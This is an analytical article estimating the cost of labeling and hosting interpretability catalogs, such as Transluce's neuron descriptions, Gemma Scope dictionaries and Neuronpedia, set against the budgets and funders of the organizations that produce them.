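Labeling a full catalog takes very little of a nonprofit lab's budget. Transluce's neuron catalog cost $21,125, about 1% of the lab's spending in 2024. Training a large suite of dictionaries, scoring every label and running a public website can each cost far more, so money probably limits these parts of the work most.

Google DeepMind, Alibaba and a group at Fudan University trained the largest open suites of dictionaries. Nonprofits have mostly labeled dictionaries, tested the labels, hosted the results and built tools. There are many exceptions, and companies also pay for some of the nonprofits' work.

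### Who paid for what

Transluce paid for its catalog almost entirely with donations. Its first tax return, which the website Siviq republishes, covers May 29 to December 31, 2024. Transluce took in $6.9 million in that time, nearly all from contributions and grants, and spent $1.7 million.

EleutherAI labeled dictionary features with funding from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and computing power from CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs. The market prices in EleutherAI's papers may therefore be higher than what it paid.

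DeepMind trained both Gemma Scope suites and gave them away, and Neuronpedia hosts pages for browsing them. Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Anthropic and its parent organization, Decode Research, among its supporters. *Regranting in 2026* adds the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Superalignment Fast Grants, which was an OpenAI program.

Decode also raised money to label DeepMind's dictionaries. In *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, a request on the charity funding platform Manifund, it planned to make and label 40 million dashboards (pages that show a latent's exemplars and statistics). The whole grant would go to compute. At $160 per million, the labels would cost about $6,400.

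Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, suggested the request and expected to fund at least part of it. He has a budget of charitable donations to distribute through Manifund, so DeepMind may not have paid for these labels.

The request originally gave few details. Johnny Lin, Neuronpedia's founder, explained that DeepMind might not have wanted some details made public, and he added more after a commenter asked for transparency. In this case, the partnership with DeepMind limited openness more than cost did, at least briefly.

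### What Transluce has released

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues released their neuron descriptions and said they planned to release the explainer and simulator models too. Both are now available on Transluce's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, as `llama_8b_explainer` and `llama_8b_simulator`, last updated on October 31, 2024. They are fine-tuned versions of Llama, so Meta's license terms probably apply.

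The software index Ecosyste.ms lists the code for generating descriptions under an MIT license, which allows almost any use. The same repository contains Monitor, Transluce's interface for exploring and changing neuron activity.

The descriptions are harder to find. Transluce's Hugging Face profile listed no public datasets in June 2026, but the lab's fundraising appeal on Manifund, *Transluce*, reports more than 12,000 downloads of the descriptions.

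### Exceptions to the division of labor

EleutherAI trained its own dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, and Neuronpedia hosts them. Neuronpedia's staff also train dictionaries. David Chanin, a co-author of its newsletters, has five entries on the site's list of releases, including dictionaries for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Neuronpedia's Hugging Face account shows the Qwen dictionaries under Decode's name.

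These releases fit the earlier estimate that a small lab can afford a dictionary or two but not a suite like Gemma Scope. Independent researchers often train dictionaries for only some of a model's layers. For example, Neuronpedia has dictionaries by Arditi and Chen for seven of the 32 layers in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Companies don't always release full suites either. The dictionary Neuronpedia hosts from Goodfire, an interpretability company, covers one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. Companies and nonprofits differ mostly in how much they train, with a lot of overlap.

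Some organizations share the work of a single release. For *Open source circuit tracing*, Anthropic fellows worked with Decode on a library for tracing how a model reaches an answer, and Neuronpedia hosted the interface. Anthropic didn't have to run a public website itself, and the nonprofit could offer its users a new tool.

### The bills as a share of the budgets

The available budget figures are uneven. Those for Transluce are its 2024 spending and a fundraising target of $11 million "for this year", from an appeal published around the end of 2025. *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile by the accounting software company Holdings, gives EleutherAI's annual revenue as $2.8 million but does not give the year.

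Decode doesn't seem to publish a current budget. According to its donation page, *Decode*, it is hosted by an organization called Ashgro, so its finances may not appear in a separate tax return. The best available substitute is an old funding request in Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, where Neuronpedia asked for $250,000 to operate for a year from February 2023. Lin has since closed the request because it no longer reflects the project's situation.

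This table divides the earlier cost estimates by each budget. Only the neuron catalog's bill is a published cost:

| Job | Cost | Transluce, 2024 spending ($1.7M) | Transluce, target ($11M) | EleutherAI, revenue ($2.8M) | Neuronpedia, 2023 request ($250,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama neurons, careful recipe | $21,125 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemma Scope labels, cheap recipe | $5,400 | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
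| Gemma Scope labels with fuzzing scores | $235,000 | 14% | 2.1% | 8.4% | 94% |
| Llama Scope labels, careful recipe | $483,000 | 28% | 4.4% | 17% | 193% |
| Training Gemma Scope | $110,000 to $550,000 | 6% to 32% | 1% to 5% | 4% to 20% | 44% to 220% |

Any of these organizations could afford cheap labels. Generating EleutherAI's published Gemma Scope descriptions would cost at most 0.15% of its revenue, and scoring all of them by fuzzing and detection would cost about 3%. EleutherAI scored samples instead, possibly because of the cost, but a sample was also enough for the paper's comparisons.

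A suite on DeepMind's scale is much harder to afford once storage is counted as well as training. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2. Renting that much space would cost $2.2 million a month at the rate assumed earlier, $0.02 per gigabyte per month. EleutherAI's yearly revenue would cover less than six weeks of that. A nonprofit could avoid most of this cost by training all its dictionaries in a single pass.

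### Was cost why Transluce chose neurons?

Choi and colleagues say that neuron descriptions are useful "without the computational overhead of training SAEs". Transluce could probably have afforded to train SAEs, and Choi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. By the formula for training costs, training one 32K dictionary for each of Llama's 32 layers would take about 1,200 A100-hours and cost about $2,150. This assumes 8 billion tokens of text and one shared pass through the model.

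Describing those latents with Transluce's recipe would cost $24,100. The whole project would cost about $26,000, only $5,000 more than the neuron catalog. Slow code and failed runs could make training several times as expensive, but even $10,000 for training would have been 0.6% of Transluce's spending in 2024.

Staff time could have been a larger obstacle. Transluce had seven employees and spent $788,939 on pay and benefits in about seven months. That averages at least $15,900 per employee per month, so two months of one person's work on training would have cost more than the entire neuron catalog. Transluce also had little time, since it published the catalog less than five months after the start of its first tax year.

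Neurons also have advantages for research. Choi and colleagues suggest that a "bible" neuron that fires on unrelated text could help explain a model's mistakes, if superposition has put several concepts in the same neuron. A dictionary that separated those concepts might hide the overlap that caused the mistakes. Neurons are also part of the model's computation, which a dictionary only approximates.

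The founders' letter, *Introducing Transluce*, compares an AI system to a vast cavern and describes teams of AI agents mapping every part of it. The founders want to direct "massive computational power" at the problem, in line with the "bitter lesson", the idea that simple methods with more compute and data tend to beat specialized ones. A lab with this plan is willing to use a lot of compute, though it may prefer to use it for explainers and agents instead of dictionaries.

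Transluce's later work also suggests that it really thinks neurons are useful. Its work on neuron circuits came after the catalog, so it can't explain the original choice, but it gives Transluce a reason to keep working with neurons. Nanda leads the team that made Gemma Scope, but in a comment on the appeal praised Transluce for arguing that "circuit finding works fine with neurons" without transcoders. Nanda has funded groups that work on both neurons and latents, with public donations that include $10,000 to Transluce and $6,800 to support Decode's projects.

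Avoiding SAE training was probably convenient for Transluce but not the deciding factor. The lab's current plans also suggest that price isn't what prevents it from making another catalog. In its fundraising appeal, the lab plans to put 60% of new money toward scaling existing research, including a tenfold increase in the compute budget, but doesn't mention describing the neurons of a newer model. A catalog of the same size and price would use only 0.2% of the $11 million target.

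DeepMind's motives are also partly unclear. In its announcement of Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind says the tools are meant to help safety researchers study problems such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. Google may also benefit if more researchers study Gemma instead of a competitor's model, although the announcement doesn't give this as a reason.

### Keeping a catalog online

Neuronpedia offers more than five terabytes of activations, descriptions and other data. Storing five terabytes would cost about $100 a month at the price assumed above. Running models for visitors costs much more, because searching with custom text or turning latents up and down requires GPUs with the model already in memory.

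Llama 3.3 70B, for example, needs about 140 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, which takes at least two H100s. Running two all year at $2.50 per hour each would cost $43,800, about twice Transluce's bill for its whole catalog. When Neuronpedia added this model, it limited each request to four prompts of up to 256 tokens. It didn't give a reason, but the limit would help keep GPU costs down.

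These costs were already a concern for Neuronpedia in 2023, when it was much smaller. Its funding request that year budgeted $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, or $36,000 to $60,000 a year. The site then hosted data for GPT-2 Small and ran the model on CPUs. Its developers wanted to add GPT-2 XL, but that would have required GPUs. The site now lists dozens of models, so its costs have probably risen, although the price of computing has changed too.

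Labels also become outdated as explainers improve. At late-2026 prices, relabeling all 50 million searchable latents and vectors with the cheap recipe would cost about $5,600, or $110,000 with fuzzing scores. Neuronpedia's November 2025 refresh covered selected layers, up to about two million latents. The price of new labels alone doesn't explain why it stopped there. Staff time and the cost of checking the results may have mattered more, but Neuronpedia hasn't said.

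Better labels sometimes require a new explainer prompt, not just a newer model. For a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code, existing explainers produced labels such as "snippets of code", which could describe almost anything the model reads. Neuronpedia wrote a new explainer for Python code to get more specific labels. The OpenAI model also uses both positive and negative activations, so the team needed a new dashboard and a separate label for each.

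Visitors to Neuronpedia can do some of the relabeling. One latent in Gemma 3 12B has the label "funding and budget allocation" from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A user requested a second label from OpenAI's o4-mini, and that label specifies grants and sponsored funding for charities or projects. The site shows both. Relabeling on request directs effort to latents that someone is studying, but rarely visited latents may keep poor labels for years.

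Neuronpedia began as a game in which volunteers described neurons and received a score. According to Neuronpedia, players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The labor was free, but covering today's 50 million entries would take about 5,000 times as many submissions. Neuronpedia ended the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers.

A small team also has to keep enough people. Joseph Bloom, who helped connect Neuronpedia with DeepMind's Gemma Scope project, now works at the UK AI Security Institute. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda wrote that Decode had lost its main member with a research background, and he funded Chanin to get involved. If Neuronpedia closed, another group could continue the work using its MIT-licensed code and public data, but would need to pay for the servers and find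 people to maintain them.

### What carries over to another model

A base model and its chat version have the same neurons in the same places, so a lab can start with the existing descriptions. But chat training changes the weights, so some neurons may respond to different text. To check, the lab would collect new exemplars and score each old description once. At Transluce's rates, this would cost about $437, or 2% of the price of a new catalog. The lab could then write new descriptions only for neurons whose scores had dropped.

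Dictionaries can also carry over, as Llama Scope's residual-stream dictionaries did at every layer except the last. But even when a dictionary reconstructs activations well, some of its latents may fire on different text than before, so a lab should also check the labels.

Many teams train separate dictionaries anyway, as McDougall and colleagues did for Gemma Scope 2. Labeling the chat dictionaries with the cheap recipe would cost another $38,000. Because they started as copies of the base dictionaries, a lab could probably save money by reusing labels for latents that changed little, though no one has published an estimate of how many did.

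The Fudan group also released Llama Scope R1, for a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The model has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B, so the two models' neurons match up by position, but the group still trained new dictionaries.

Almost nothing in a catalog carries over to an unrelated model. A new architecture has different neurons, and even with the same architecture, separate training gives the neuron at the same position a different role. A catalog of dictionary features also needs new dictionaries, unless the lab uses an experimental method to adapt the old ones. The lab can still reuse its code, prompts and explainer model, which saves staff time.

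Catalogs keep falling behind because companies release new open models so often. Neuronpedia's list already includes Gemma 2, 3 and 4, but DeepMind's two suites on the list cover only Gemma 2 and 3. The site credits its Gemma 4 dictionaries to Chanin. A complete catalog can remain useful for studying one model even as it covers less and less of what people currently use.

### Labeling 3,000 latents out of 2.6 million

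A release for Gemma-4-31B avoids most of the cost of labeling by publishing a full set of dictionaries with only a few labels. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* describes SAEs with 43,008 latents for each of the model's 60 layers, or 2,580,480 in total. The dataset includes all 104 GB of SAE weights but labels only 50 latents per layer, for a total of 3,000, or about 0.1% of the latents.

The maker, Light of Baldr LLC, is a small company, but nonprofits could use the same approach. The work is licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets others change, redistribute and sell it.

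Kruger chose latents by activation statistics and by how far a layer's activations are from the model's representations of individual tokens. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o each labeled every chosen latent. The pipeline then tested the labels on new examples and trained small classifiers as a further check.

The new examples confirmed the labels only 35.8% of the time, even though Kruger describes the selected latents as the most informative in each layer. The classifiers reached 99.3% accuracy for labels in the high-confidence group. But classifier accuracy makes up 35% of the confidence score, so high accuracy helped latents qualify for the group.

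Kruger says that training SAEs is expensive but doesn't give the cost or say that it limited the number of labels. The amount of training text is also unclear. Training all 60 dictionaries on a billion tokens would cost about $400 on H100s, assuming one shared pass and the efficiency used earlier. Labeling every latent with the cheap recipe would cost about $413, so basic labels for the whole set would have been affordable.

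At the earlier per-label prices for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Kruger's more thorough method would cost about $16,000 to give every latent two labels, compared with $19 for the 3,000 selected ones. Testing the labels would add to the cost. Cost is therefore a plausible reason to label only some of the latents, but Kruger may also have preferred a small set with several checks to millions of untested labels.

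Releasing all the weights lets other researchers add labels when they need them. They would first need to find exemplars for latents outside the selected 3,000. Running 10 million tokens through the model and all 60 SAEs should take about two hours on an A100 and cost around $4, if the code runs at the speed assumed earlier. A researcher could then label 200 latents for a few cents, or all 2.6 million for about $400.
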